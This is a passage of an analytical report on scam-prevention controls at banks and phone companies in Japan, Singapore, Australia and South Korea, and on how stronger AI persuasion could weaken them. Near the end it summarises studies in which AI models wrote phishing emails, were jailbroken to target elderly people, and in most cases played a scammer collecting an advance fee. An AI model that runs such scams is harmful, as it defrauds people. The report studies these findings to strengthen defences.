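FORSMILE's *【ATMでお金が返ってくることは絶対にありません】還付金詐欺は件数が10.0%減ったのに被害額は7.2%増えた* (2026) reproduces the police table for January to August 2026. Refund scams fell 10 per cent to 2,058, but total losses rose 7 per cent to ¥4.65 billion, and the average loss rose from about ¥1.9 million to ¥2.3 million. With a daily limit of ¥100,000, a victim would have to make transfers for more than three weeks to lose ¥2.3 million. Most of the money therefore probably came from customers whom the limits did not cover, since scammers can call people in their sixties instead.

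The Osaka rule applied throughout those eight months of 2026, but in only one of the eight months of 2025 that police compared them with. The rule may therefore explain some of the national fall, and comparing Osaka's figures with its neighbours' would show how much. In Tokyo, refund scams rose 80 per cent in the first half of 2026, from 215 to 387.

Even stopping every refund scam would save little money. These scams accounted for 2 per cent of national special fraud losses in the first eight months of 2026. They made up 0.4 per cent of Kyoto's losses in 2025, according to the Kyoto police's final figures (京都府警察, *令和７年12月末の特殊詐欺認知・検挙等について（確定値）*).

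### Questions at the counter

Japanese bank staff have long asked older customers why they want to withdraw or send a large sum. Unlike an on-screen warning, staff can ask follow-up questions, and they call the police if the answers sound suspicious.

In the first half of 2026, people in Tokyo other than the victims stopped 898 scams worth ¥1.29 billion, according to the Metropolitan Police Department. Bank staff stopped 353 of these, worth ¥1.14 billion. That was slightly fewer cases than a year earlier, but the amount was 25 per cent higher. Convenience-store clerks stopped 343, worth only ¥33 million.

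For every yen that bank staff saved, Tokyo's victims lost about eight through transfers at machines and counters or by handing over cash and gold. That is a reasonable result for a control that depends on a clerk's judgement and a customer's honesty. The ratio excludes the ¥24 billion lost through online banking and cryptocurrency, where no clerk sees the customer.

### Blocking calls from abroad

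A Japanese household can ask a national centre to block all international calls to its landline, free of charge. Nagano Prefectural Police (2026) recommend this, along with caller display, which the phone company NTT East provides free to customers who are 70 or over or live with someone who is. For mobile phones, police recommend apps that block suspicious calls. Blocking every foreign number would be a nuisance for a business but would hardly affect a pensioner who knows nobody abroad.

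The police do not call from numbers that start with "+", so a caller who claims to be an officer but uses a foreign number is an impostor. But criminals also display the real numbers of Japanese police stations, and the National Police Agency tells people not to trust those either.

Tokyo police publish the type of phone number used for each scam call they identify. Because the 2026 figures cover only half a year, the table gives monthly averages.

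| Type of number | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | 936 | 1,377 | 796 |
| Japanese mobile | 29 | 213 | 244 |
| Internet phone (050 numbers) | 169 | 114 | 100 |
| Japanese landline | 187 | 71 | 33 |

Extra calls from mobile numbers replaced only about one in twenty of the missing international calls, even though the international share fell from 78 to 68 per cent and the mobile share rose from 12 to 21 per cent. Tokyo residents also reported 43 per cent fewer suspicious calls of all kinds than in the first half of 2025. Blocking may well have contributed to the fall, but scammers might also have shifted to social media. The remaining calls from Japanese mobile numbers are one reason for the stricter identity checks on phone contracts.

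Fake-police cases in Tokyo fell by 35 per cent in the first half of 2026, and losses fell by 28 per cent to ¥8.5 billion. This is weak evidence for call blocking, because the improvement did not last or spread. In July, Tokyo had 34 per cent more fake-police cases than a year earlier. Across Japan, where the same free blocking is available, cases fell only 4 per cent in the first eight months of the year and losses rose 27 per cent.

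### Sharing the account numbers

On 9 November 2026, the National Police Agency began sending the numbers of accounts used in scams to 30 financial institutions, including the largest city banks, the main online banks and Japan Post Bank. If a woman in Nagoya reports that she sent money to a supposed investment fund, her local police record the receiving account, and the agency adds it to a list compiled from all 47 prefectural forces. Each institution then searches its records for customers who have sent money to that account. If one of them finds a man in Sendai who did so last week, it tells the police. They contact the man, who may not know he is a victim, before he pays again.

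Under this scheme, a bank starts from an account that a victim has already named, so its matches should be far more accurate than ordinary fraud alerts, where the bank has to guess from the pattern of a payment. Some matches will still be wrong, because an account may have had an honest use before a criminal bought it.

Sharing account data works best against investment and romance scams, in which victims pay repeatedly over weeks. A 24-hour hold does little for these victims, but another victim's police report might well arrive between their first payment and their largest. Shared data can't help the first victim of a new account or anyone who loses everything in a single transfer, and it can't trace payments in cryptocurrency or gold.

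Police in Saitama, north of Tokyo, started the first version with local banks in October 2024. According to 日本時事新聞, which draws on one bank's description, police send the account details the business day after accepting a victim's report. The details include the holder's name, address and date of birth, so banks can also look for the same person's other accounts. By November 2025 at least 12 prefectures had a similar arrangement. Under separate agreements in 2025, Japan Post Bank, PayPay Bank and eight other banks told police about transfers that their own monitoring had flagged.

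The police documents do not specify how often the national list goes out, how quickly banks must respond, or how much money the prefectural schemes have saved. Reports also differ on how many institutions participate. Jiji Press's *Japan Police to Share Scam Account Data with Financial Firms* (2026) gives 807, while the police announcement lists 30 new agreements. The larger figure probably includes local banks that already work with their prefectural police.

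In the scheme's last step, a police officer unexpectedly contacts someone about money in their bank account, which is also how the fake-police scam begins. The agency has not said whether officers will telephone or visit. It advises people to hang up on anyone who claims to be an officer and to call a police station on a number they find independently, so the scheme will work better if officers expect people to do this.

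Another scheme lets banks and police trace, freeze and recover stolen money after it has been transferred. Eleven more banks joined on 1 October 2026, bringing the total to 20, according to FinWave Japan's *警察庁、特殊詐欺被害金の追跡枠組みを11行拡大 ネット銀行など計20行体制へ* (2026). Under a 2007 law, victims can claim a share of whatever remains in a frozen account, so faster freezing increases the amount they get back.

### Did the controls move the fraud?

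The simplest explanation for the Japanese figures, that criminals moved online after banks restricted cash machines, is partly right for older victims. People in their sixties and seventies lost ¥53 billion to fake police officers in 2025, more than half the total, and some of them might previously have lost money at a cash machine instead.

But the cash-machine limits never applied to many of the new victims. People in their twenties and thirties made up 36 per cent of fake-police cases in 2025, and those in their thirties were the largest age group. Displacement alone is also unlikely to explain the rise in losses. Refund scams have cost victims a few billion yen a year, while annual losses to the older kinds of special fraud grew by ¥114 billion between 2021 and 2025. Even without the limits, criminals would have had a strong reason to exploit online banking, because it lets victims send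 their life savings from home.

Tokyo's losses rose 46 per cent because of social-media investment and romance scams, which went from ¥8.5 billion to ¥20.1 billion. Losses to all other special fraud fell slightly, from ¥15.1 billion to ¥14.4 billion. Phone and cash-machine controls do little to stop these investment and romance scams. In 99 per cent of the investment cases, the victim was talking to the scammer on the messaging app LINE when they lost the money. LINE is therefore a possible place to stop the scams, but banks and phone companies don't control it.

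Gold is a clearer case of criminals working around bank controls. A fake officer tells the victim to buy gold bars and hand them over for inspection. The bank sees a payment to a genuine dealer whose name matches the account, and has no mule account to freeze afterwards. Fake officers took ¥5.8 billion of gold, according to police figures reported in 2026. Tokyo's payment table combines gold with cash, so it does not show whether gold is replacing other methods or adding to them.

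Criminals have adapted in a different way to target companies. Police have reported automated calls that appear to come from a company's own bank and ask staff to press a key. The call then connects them to a person who gets an email address and sends a link to a fake banking site. In March 2025 Yamagata Railway, a small local operator, lost about ¥100 million this way. The criminals log in and make the transfer themselves, so this is unauthorised fraud, which police count separately from special fraud. Special fraud figures could therefore fall while this crime rises.

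Forcing criminals back to cash and cards is still useful because someone has to collect them in person. Of the 334 people whom Tokyo police arrested for special fraud in the first half of 2026, 165 were collectors, 56 were people who withdrew the money, and only six were ringleaders. Police learn less about a gang from its couriers than they would like, but when victims transfer money online, there is no courier to arrest at the door.

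Cash-machine limits probably reduced refund scams for a few years and pushed some gangs towards card theft, and foreign-call blocking probably reduced the number of scam calls. Neither control explains most of the growth in losses, and none of the published comparisons includes a group that the controls did not affect. The account-sharing scheme began too recently to have affected any figure in this section.

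### What police say about AI

Tokyo police record victims' ages, the app on which they met the scammer, the type of phone number and the way they paid, but not whether the scammer used AI. The national table of scam types has no category for AI use either, so these figures can't show how many Japanese victims heard a cloned voice or saw a synthetic face.

The Miyazaki Prefectural Police (宮崎県警察) gave two main reasons why police made fake-police fraud a separate category. Victims were no longer nearly all elderly, and criminals were using video calls and social media messages as well as the phone. The category would not distinguish a caller in a rented uniform from one using a synthetic face.

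The National Police Agency tells the public that officers do not show their badges and question people over a video call, and do not send arrest warrants by social media. This advice works equally well whether the face on the screen is real or synthetic, because people do not have to tell the difference.

Cloned voices should help criminals most in scams where the caller poses as a relative. These scams are growing again, with cases across Japan up 21 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. But Nagano police, who saw a jump in July, give examples in which the caller does not imitate the son. The caller might say that the son has made money on shares and named his parents to receive the dividend, and someone posing as a lawyer then collects cash. This does not require a cloned voice, so the increase is weak evidence of AI use.

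Translation software could let foreign gangs scam people in Japanese without Japanese speakers. At least one gang still relied on Japanese speakers in 2025, when Aichi police arrested 29 Japanese nationals over phone scams run from Cambodia. The arrests do not show how much other gangs use translation software.

Japan does not appear to have published any measured results from detecting synthetic voices or video in scams. The measures in the Tokyo report are call blocking, public warnings, bank monitoring, shared account data and pressure on cryptocurrency exchanges. Nagano police recommend an NTT East adapter for landlines that passes recorded calls to software. Like the screening tools on mobile phones, the software checks for the language of a scam, not for synthetic voices.

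## Singapore, Australia and South Korea

South Korea uses both detection and phone controls against phone scams. Its phone operators offer software to detect cloned voices, and they also cut off scammers' numbers when police ask. Singapore has concentrated on controls on bank accounts, and lets police stop people from sending their own money. Australia has concentrated on sharing information between firms, and has passed a law whose main duties start in 2027.

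### Singapore: stopping a victim who wants to pay

Most payment controls let a payment through if the victim insists. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets police stop it anyway. If officers reasonably believe that someone is about to send money to a scammer and cannot talk them out of it, they can order banks to block that person's transfers, cash-machine withdrawals and use of credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it. The person can ask for money to live on and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

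The objection to this power is that the state overrides an adult who has committed no crime, and that a mistaken order could ruin a genuine deal. The argument for it is that a victim of a long investment or romance scam may trust the scammer more than the police, so warnings, delays and phone calls all fail. The Singapore Police Force has rarely used the power, issuing 18 orders by 30 June 2026, in a year with roughly 34,500 reported scams. Even if each order had saved S$1 million, far more than the average investment scam loss of S$75,000, the total would be about 2 per cent of a year's losses. The power may also help officers persuade victims who know that they could use it, but the figures don't measure this effect.

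Many more people have restricted their own accounts. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked nearly S$49 billion of savings, an average of S$83,000 each. Customers who lock their savings are probably more careful than most, so the total does not measure the losses prevented.

Major retail banks also make customers wait before a higher transfer limit or new contact details take effect. Since October 2025 they have blocked or held payments that drain large sums from accounts with substantial balances.

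Singapore divides liability between banks and phone companies differently from the UK. Under the Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, each firm has a list of duties and pays for losses if it neglects them. Suppose a thief takes S$20,000 from a customer who received a text and entered her password on a fake bank website. If the bank failed to alert her to the transfer, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter out the text, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

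The framework covers only phishing of this kind, where the thief makes the payment. In 80.8 per cent of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves. Someone who sends money after hearing a cloned voice has no claim under the framework, but the UK's refund rule would usually cover an individual who did the same.

### Did Singapore's losses fall because of the banks?

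| First half of | Scam cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,576 | S$342.1m |
| 2023 | 22,853 | S$309.4m |
| 2024 | 26,563 | S$522.4m |
| 2025 | 19,644 | S$500.2m |
| 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6m |

Scam cases in Singapore fell 26 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The newest bank controls, the restriction power and the holds on payments that drain an account, came later. Police recorded 37,308 scams in 2025, down from 51,501 the year before, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026).

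Losses barely changed in the first half of 2025, then fell 18 per cent over the following year, while cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell 24.5 per cent. Holds on large payments should have this effect, so the timing supports the banks' controls as an explanation. However, Singapore also began restricting known mules' access to accounts and phone lines in October 2025, and introduced caning for scam offences on 30 December.

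The 2026 loss figure may also rise. The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) reports that police first put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million, then raised this to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases. The figure for the first half of 2025 has since risen from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million. An upward revision of 22 per cent would cancel the 2026 fall in losses. The fall in cases is more certain, because revisions barely change case counts. Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) gave 19,665 cases for the first half of that year, only 21 more than the current figure.

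Phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million, although cases fell by only 18 per cent. Phishing is the only type of scam that the liability framework covers, and banks had until June 2025 to meet its requirement to monitor payments in real time. The fall in losses is the best sign that the framework worked, though other measures against phishing began in the same period.

Losses to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive, nearly tripled from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million, while losses to all other scams fell by 26 per cent. The deepfake video call that cost the finance director's company US$499,000 in March 2025 was an executive impersonation of this kind. A control designed for personal savings does not protect a finance department.

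Scams that begin with a phone call fell by about half, from 3,206 cases to 1,631. Among these, "fake friend" calls, in which the caller pretends to be someone the victim knows, fell from 1,052 cases to 353, even though voice cloning should help with that scam more than almost any other. By mid-2026 more than 1.3 million subscribers had chosen to block calls from abroad, which probably contributed to the decline. Some impostors may have moved to text. Impersonation on social media, mostly through hijacked WhatsApp accounts, rose by 190 cases, equal to about a quarter of the drop in fake friend calls.

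Police also report that scammers now ask victims to deposit cash at machines or hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person. Cryptocurrency losses fell 43 per cent to S$65.5 million. Criminals appear to use methods that a bank or exchange cannot easily reverse, as they have in Japan, but the police do not publish a total for these handovers.

Singapore police still stop or freeze a good deal of money after a scam has started. They froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, equal to 24 per cent of reported losses, though victims do not automatically get frozen money back. They also look for victims who have not yet realised they are being scammed. *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (Singapore Police Force, 2026) reports that police averted more than S$38 million in losses in two months, a figure that depends on guesses about what each victim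 would have gone on to pay.

### Australia: a fall before the law

Australia opened its National Anti-Scam Centre on 1 July 2023 inside the competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC. The centre collects reports from the public, police and industry, and passes suspect websites, phone numbers and accounts to companies that can block them. It also runs "fusion cells", temporary teams of officials and firms that each work on one type of scam.

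The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) estimates that the centre's removal of scam websites avoided A$89.4 million of losses in 2025. The estimate uses the average loss per reported website, so it assumes that the removed sites would otherwise have cost victims as much, on average, as the reported ones, and that scammers did not replace them.

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The government named the businesses the framework covers in May 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). ASIC, the regulator responsible for the banks, says on its *Scams Prevention Framework* page that most duties start on 31 March 2027.

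Unlike the UK, Australia plans to hold platforms as well as banks responsible for failures. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention and a right for victims to sue. The draft rules would also automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000. The median loss reported to Scamwatch, the centre's public reporting service, was A$400 in 2025, so this refund would cover more than half of the victims who report to Scamwatch but only a small part of the money they lose.

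Set against these dates, reported losses look like this:

| Year | Reported losses | What began |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8bn | |
| 2022 | A$3.1bn | |
| 2023 | A$2.7bn | National Anti-Scam Centre, from July |
| 2024 | A$2.0bn | |
| 2025 | A$2.18bn | Payee name checks, during the year |

Australia's scam losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, before parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework and banks adopted a common payee name check. They rose 7.8 per cent in 2025, the year the checks arrived. They were still 29.7 per cent below their peak that year, according to the ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. The National Anti-Scam Centre may have contributed to the fall, but it was open for only half of 2023, when losses fell by A$400 million. Banks and phone companies also introduced voluntary measures in these years, and 2022 may have been an unusually bad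 year.

The rise in losses in 2025 does not show that payee name checks failed. Losses to payment redirection, the altered-invoice scam that the checks are best suited to, rose 9.3 per cent to A$166.8 million, but banks introduced the checks at different times, and 18 per cent of customer-owned banks still lacked them at the end of the year. A fair test needs a full year in which nearly every bank runs the checks.

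Consumer groups used the increase to press for faster action. Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction* says the framework was "gathering dust" while losses rose. The criticism of the delay is fair, but the centre's own total is an unreliable measure of such a small rise. It combines five sources and tries to remove duplicates, which became harder to find in 2025 when the banks' data exchange stopped revealing which banks contribute. Nearly all the growth came from a miscellaneous category, which rose by A$290 million, while losses to investment, romance and remote-access scams fell.

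Figures for 2026 are also ambiguous. Money magazine's *Why smart people still fall for scams* (2026) puts Scamwatch losses at A$157 million in the first half, down 25 per cent from A$210 million a year earlier. But in August 2025 the National Anti-Scam Centre (2025) put the earlier figure at A$173.8 million, which would make the fall only 10 per cent. Victims reported another A$397.5 million in losses to the police service, ReportCyber. Across both services, losses rose 1 per cent while reports fell 11 per cent, according to Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* (2026).

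Individual banks report better results. ANZ (2026) says its customers' scam losses were 24 per cent lower from October 2025 to June 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. A fall at one bank might mean that its controls stopped scams or that criminals moved to other banks' customers.

The signs that scammers changed method are clearer. In Scamwatch reports for 2025, losses from phone calls fell by A$34.7 million and losses from online contact rose by A$28.4 million. Cryptocurrency overtook bank transfers as the payment method with the largest losses, at A$121.3 million against A$118.1 million. People can pay many exchanges from an ordinary bank account, but Australia also has more than 2,000 cryptocurrency cash machines, which convert cash into cryptocurrency without a bank seeing the payment. Tasmanian police investigated the state's 15 biggest users of these machines and found that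 all were scam victims. AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, has since limited cash deposits at the machines to A$5,000.

### South Korea: both defences at once

For more than a decade, South Korea has made account holders wait 30 minutes before they can withdraw a transfer of ₩1 million or more at a cash machine. If the victim realises in that time, the bank can freeze the account before a money mule takes out the cash. The delay doesn't help if the scammer keeps the victim on the phone for an hour.

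Criminals in South Korea got around the withdrawal delay by sending someone to collect cash from victims in person. According to Korean police figures, these collections rose from about 9 per cent of voice-phishing cases in 2019 to 73 per cent in 2021. Voice phishing is the Korean term for phone scams, usually by callers posing as prosecutors, banks or lenders. The shift came years after the delay began, so stricter rules on opening accounts probably contributed too.

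Detection of synthetic content is newer. In 2025 the South Korean phone operators LG Uplus and KT added software that warns customers during a call if the caller's voice sounds synthetic. KT's service also looks for the wording of a scam and compares the caller's voice with recordings of known fraudsters. KT has advertised accuracy above 90 per cent, but that figure doesn't show the sensitivity or the false-positive rate.

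KT also uses AI to search network data for relay devices, similar to the SIM boxes used elsewhere, that make a foreign call appear to come from a Korean mobile. Because the software does not analyse voices, a better voice generator would not help criminals hide these devices. Police using its results seized 5,580 devices and arrested 84 suspects, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Crackdown on Phone Number Spoofing Reduces Phishing Scams in South Korea* (2026).

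South Korea's government set up a task force in August 2025 and a joint police response unit in September. Reported voice phishing then fell for ten months in a row. Money Today (2026) reports 12,554 cases from October 2025 to July 2026, 39.9 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and a 43.2 per cent fall in losses to ₩632.4 billion. Digital Today's *Voice phishing incidents losses fall for fourth straight month* reports a 22.4 per cent drop in losses for the first four months, which implies a drop of about 57 per cent for the next six.

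These percentages look so large partly because the year before was so bad. Financial News' *Damage in the First Half Alone Reaches 640 Billion* (2025) reports that losses rose 98 per cent in the first half of 2025. There had also been an earlier improvement, which The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Government Joint Task Force Launched 1 Year Ago* linked to a previous investigation team:

| Period | Average monthly losses |
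|---|---|
| 2022 | ₩45bn |
| January–June 2023 | ₩34bn |
| January–June 2025 | ₩107bn |
| October 2025–January 2026 | ₩88bn |
| February–July 2026 | ₩47bn |

Losses have therefore returned to about their 2022 level. The controls may well have ended a surge, but the previous improvement did not last, and it is too early to say whether this one will.

South Korea's government attributes the decline in phishing to AI and phone technology that stop scams before they start, but the police head of national investigations linked it to the new response unit and to the return of suspects from Cambodia in early October (Financial News, *Police Report Decline in Phishing Crimes Starting October*, 2025). Police also caught 26,130 suspects in a five-month crackdown (Financial News, *Massive crackdown on phishing crimes over five months*, 2026).

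The order of events favours the police account of how the fall began. Cloned-voice alerts were on sale by the summer of 2025, but cases kept rising until September. The Korea Times (2026) reports that cases were 32.8 per cent lower in October. Operators began cutting off reported numbers within ten minutes only in late November, so that measure could explain why the fall deepened but not why it started. The official totals do not separate scams interrupted by cloned-voice alerts from scams prevented by blocking numbers. South Korea's experience therefore shows that a country can run both defences, but not how much voice detection adds.

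The voice phishing figures also exclude much of the country's fraud, because police count investment chatrooms, fake side jobs, romance scams and bogus bookings separately. Losses to these scams were ₩293.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about ₩98 billion a month, well above the monthly average for voice phishing since October. These losses fell 11.7 per cent from the previous quarter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Action*, so there is no sign that phone scammers switched to these scams on a large scale, although a comparison of two quarters is weak evidence.

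### Comparing the countries

| Country | Main controls and when they began | Change in losses | Signs of displacement | Evidence that the controls caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Liability for phishing, December 2024; account restriction, July 2025; holds on draining payments, October 2025 | Down 18% in the first half of 2026, before revisions | To cash, gold and watches | Moderate for phishing, weak for the total |
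| Australia | Anti-Scam Centre, July 2023; payee name checks, 2025; main legal duties, March 2027 | Down about a third from 2022 to 2024, then up 7.8% in 2025 | From calls to online contact, and from bank transfers to cryptocurrency | Weak, since most of the fall came first |
| South Korea | Withdrawal delay, 2012; cloned-voice alerts, 2025; fast number blocking, November 2025 | Voice phishing down 43% from October 2025 to July 2026 | Earlier, to cash collected in person | Weak for any one control, because arrests rose too |
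| UK | Refund rule, October 2024 | Down 21% in the first year by payment date, but claims are rising again | To foreign and cryptocurrency payments | Moderate |
| Japan | Cash-machine limits, from 2016; shared account lists, November 2026 | Older kinds of special fraud up fivefold from 2021 to 2025 | To card theft, and possibly gold | Weak |

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the countries, because each country counts different things. Singapore's total includes fake online shops and stolen passwords, while South Korea's main figure covers only voice phishing. Including the scams South Korea counts separately, at their early-2026 rate, would make its losses about two and a half times as large. Changes over time are safer to compare than levels, but they also depend on which scams each country counts.

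Reporting rates also differ, and the controls can change them. A refund rule like the UK's can raise recorded fraud by giving victims a reason to report it. In an Australian government survey, about 71 per cent of people who had experienced a scam were in touch with an authority about it. The same survey found around 80,000 fewer victims in 2024–25 than a year before, while the banks' data exchange recorded 22 per cent more reports with losses in 2025. The two sources suggest opposite trends, although their periods overlap only partly and the exchange's membership may have changed.

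Governments also rarely change one thing at a time. In the eight months from July 2025, Singapore introduced the restriction power, limits on known mules, holds on payments that would drain an account, caning and a ten-card limit on SIMs. Some causes cross borders. If raids on scam compounds in Cambodia cut calls to Seoul, they may have cut calls to Singapore in the same months, and both governments' reforms would appear to be working.

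Comparisons inside one country avoid many of these problems. Australia could compare altered-invoice losses at the customer-owned banks that had payee name checks at the end of 2025 with losses at those that did not, after checking that losses in the two groups had followed similar trends before the name checks began. Korean operators could turn on cloned-voice alerts for a randomly chosen half of their customers and compare losses between the two halves, which would measure the benefit of voice detection better than national totals can.

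## What better AI changes at the payment stage

People probably ran most of the scams behind these national figures, with AI helping at some stages. A more convincing voice clone does not make a transfer to a mule account look normal to the bank's software. But most payment controls also depend on people, such as a customer who reads a warning, a clerk who asks a good question, or another victim who reports the account. Better AI could influence some of these people, or give them far more scams to deal with.

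| Control | What it assumes | How stronger AI could weaken it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee name check | The victim treats a wrong name as a reason to stop | An instant, plausible excuse for the mismatch | Human scammers do this; AI's added effect is unmeasured |
| Warning | The victim has doubts or recognises the scam | A better story, and an answer to every doubt | Persuasion experiments, none with a bank warning |
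| Hold or cooling-off period | Somebody discovers the fraud before it ends | Constant contact during the delay, and cheaper long scams | Scam compounds use AI to write messages; its effect on holds is conjecture |
| Call from the bank | The victim tells the truth, or staff notice a lie | Better cover stories and forged documents | Victims already mislead banks; AI's added effect is unmeasured |
| Limits and checks on large payments | Small scams are not worth the labour | Conversations that cost almost nothing | Simulations only |
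| Freezing and shared account lists | Mule accounts are scarce and victims report them | Automated recruitment and fake identities | Banks have seen deepfakes at account opening; automated recruitment is conjecture |

### Customers who mislead their bank

Human scammers already defeat several of these controls, so AI is best compared with a competent criminal. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, examined 60 confirmed cases at six firms for *Combating romance fraud* (2025). In 42 per cent of cases, the victim gave the firm a misleading explanation, often under the scammer's influence. One victim supplied fabricated documents to justify a payment. Another made 403 payments in a year, averaging about £180 and totalling over £72,000, and the firm did not notice the pattern.

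Some of these failures had little to do with clever deception. One customer told staff that a partner in the military could only accept cryptocurrency sent to Iraq, and showed them screenshots of the conversation. Staff intervened four times without recognising the fraud. Better training would have helped in that case, whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

The review covered only people who lost money, so it cannot show how often a bank's questions work. It does include some cases where they eventually worked. In one, a staff member sent a customer case studies of romance scams and rang back later, by which time the customer also suspected fraud. Another firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. Breaking a long deception seems to take repeated contact rather than a single call during a 24-hour hold.

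### AI as a persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people. In one of its four experiments, 2,888 people each had a short text conversation and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to an AI model, some to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, and a control group talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. The AI raised donations by about 21p per person over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7p.

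Much of the advantage probably came from volume. In the team's experiments on political opinions, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while champion debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI caller might therefore have a smaller advantage over a human one, because both are limited to the speed of speech. Most investment and romance scams are carried out in text, where the advantage would be largest. A scammer's AI can also invent facts, and in these experiments false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

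Donating up to £1 that the researchers had just provided is very different from transferring one's own savings. The charity was real, and nobody warned the donors against giving. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them a new bonus and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This does not show that a one-day hold would let the persuasion wear off, because nobody measured the effect after a day and a scammer can keep writing during the hold.

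In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to a real scam. They recruited volunteers for a study of online relationships and asked them to text two partners every day for a week. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI agent and the other a person. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent installed it for the AI and 18 per cent for the human, a difference of about six people. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

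The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps. Installing the apps cost the volunteers nothing, and the researchers had told them to keep talking for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets stop replying.

The same researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. From late 2024 onwards they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model, though falling prices could change that. Senior staff always took over to get the money, because that stage required improvisation and quick answers to resistance. The victim also meets the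 bank's controls at that stage, so the trial tested AI on the part of the scam that comes before those controls.

Phishing trials measure an even earlier step, whether someone clicks a link. AI improved quickly at this. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a trial with 112 participants, 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people designed using expert rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54 per cent of recipients clicked on automated emails, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent in a control group.

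In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people, or 11 per cent, clicked. The lower click rate does not show that older people are harder to fool, since the emails were different and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email. The trial also had no human-written emails for comparison. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. This is only one case, but it shows a control can stop the payment after the deception has worked.

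AI can also hold a scam conversation by phone. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) summarises controlled experiments with ViKing, an automated calling system that extracted sensitive information at substantial rates. But none of these trials included a warning, hold or phone call from a bank, so it is unknown whether AI can keep a victim committed through a day's delay.

If AI can keep victims reassured during a hold, holds will save fewer people. A 24-hour hold saves half the victims of a scam if half of them realise the truth within a day. If constant reassurance stretched that time to three days, and the chance of realising was the same in every hour, the hold would save about 21 per cent. Both times are invented. Researchers could measure the real effect safely by adapting the mock banking app that Akesson and colleagues used. They could randomly assign participants a human coach, an AI coach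 or no coach, then show them a warning and make them wait before paying.

### Longer scams and smaller payments

Even an AI no more persuasive than a human scammer would change which scams are profitable, because it lowers the cost of talking to victims. Investment and romance scams have needed weeks of labour per victim, and they outlast most payment delays. If that labour costs less, criminals can run more of these scams, and a larger share of fraud will be the kind that payment holds barely affect.

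At the other extreme, AI conversation costs so little that very small thefts become worthwhile. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, told ten commercially available AI models to play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or half if the buyer hesitates. The same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61 per cent), and all 1,200 together cost at most $18 to run.

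The 61 per cent figure mainly reflects how readily the models ran the scam, and is a poor guide to how many people would fall for it. Squire's instructions told every simulated buyer to want the furniture and to be willing to pay for delivery. The most suspicious kind of buyer, who wanted proof of a real person behind the offer, paid in only 21 per cent of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The models' compliance still matters because a criminal needs only one model that will run the scam. Grok refused all 120 times, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take payment only on delivery, but other models collected payment in most of their conversations.

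If only one real conversation in a thousand led to a $70 payment, the AI model would cost about $15 per victim. The scammer would still have to reach a thousand interested buyers and keep the marketplace and payment accounts open, and Squire tested neither.

Small payments avoid many of the banks' fraud controls, because alerts on them would overwhelm fraud staff. The excess of up to £100 on UK refunds may also leave someone who loses £50 with little reason to report it, which could weaken shared lists of suspect accounts. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) reports that the average fraudulent payment started through UK third-party apps and websites fell from about £951 to £676 in one quarter. Scams that cost less to run would produce such a fall, but this is only one quarter and nothing links the fall to AI.

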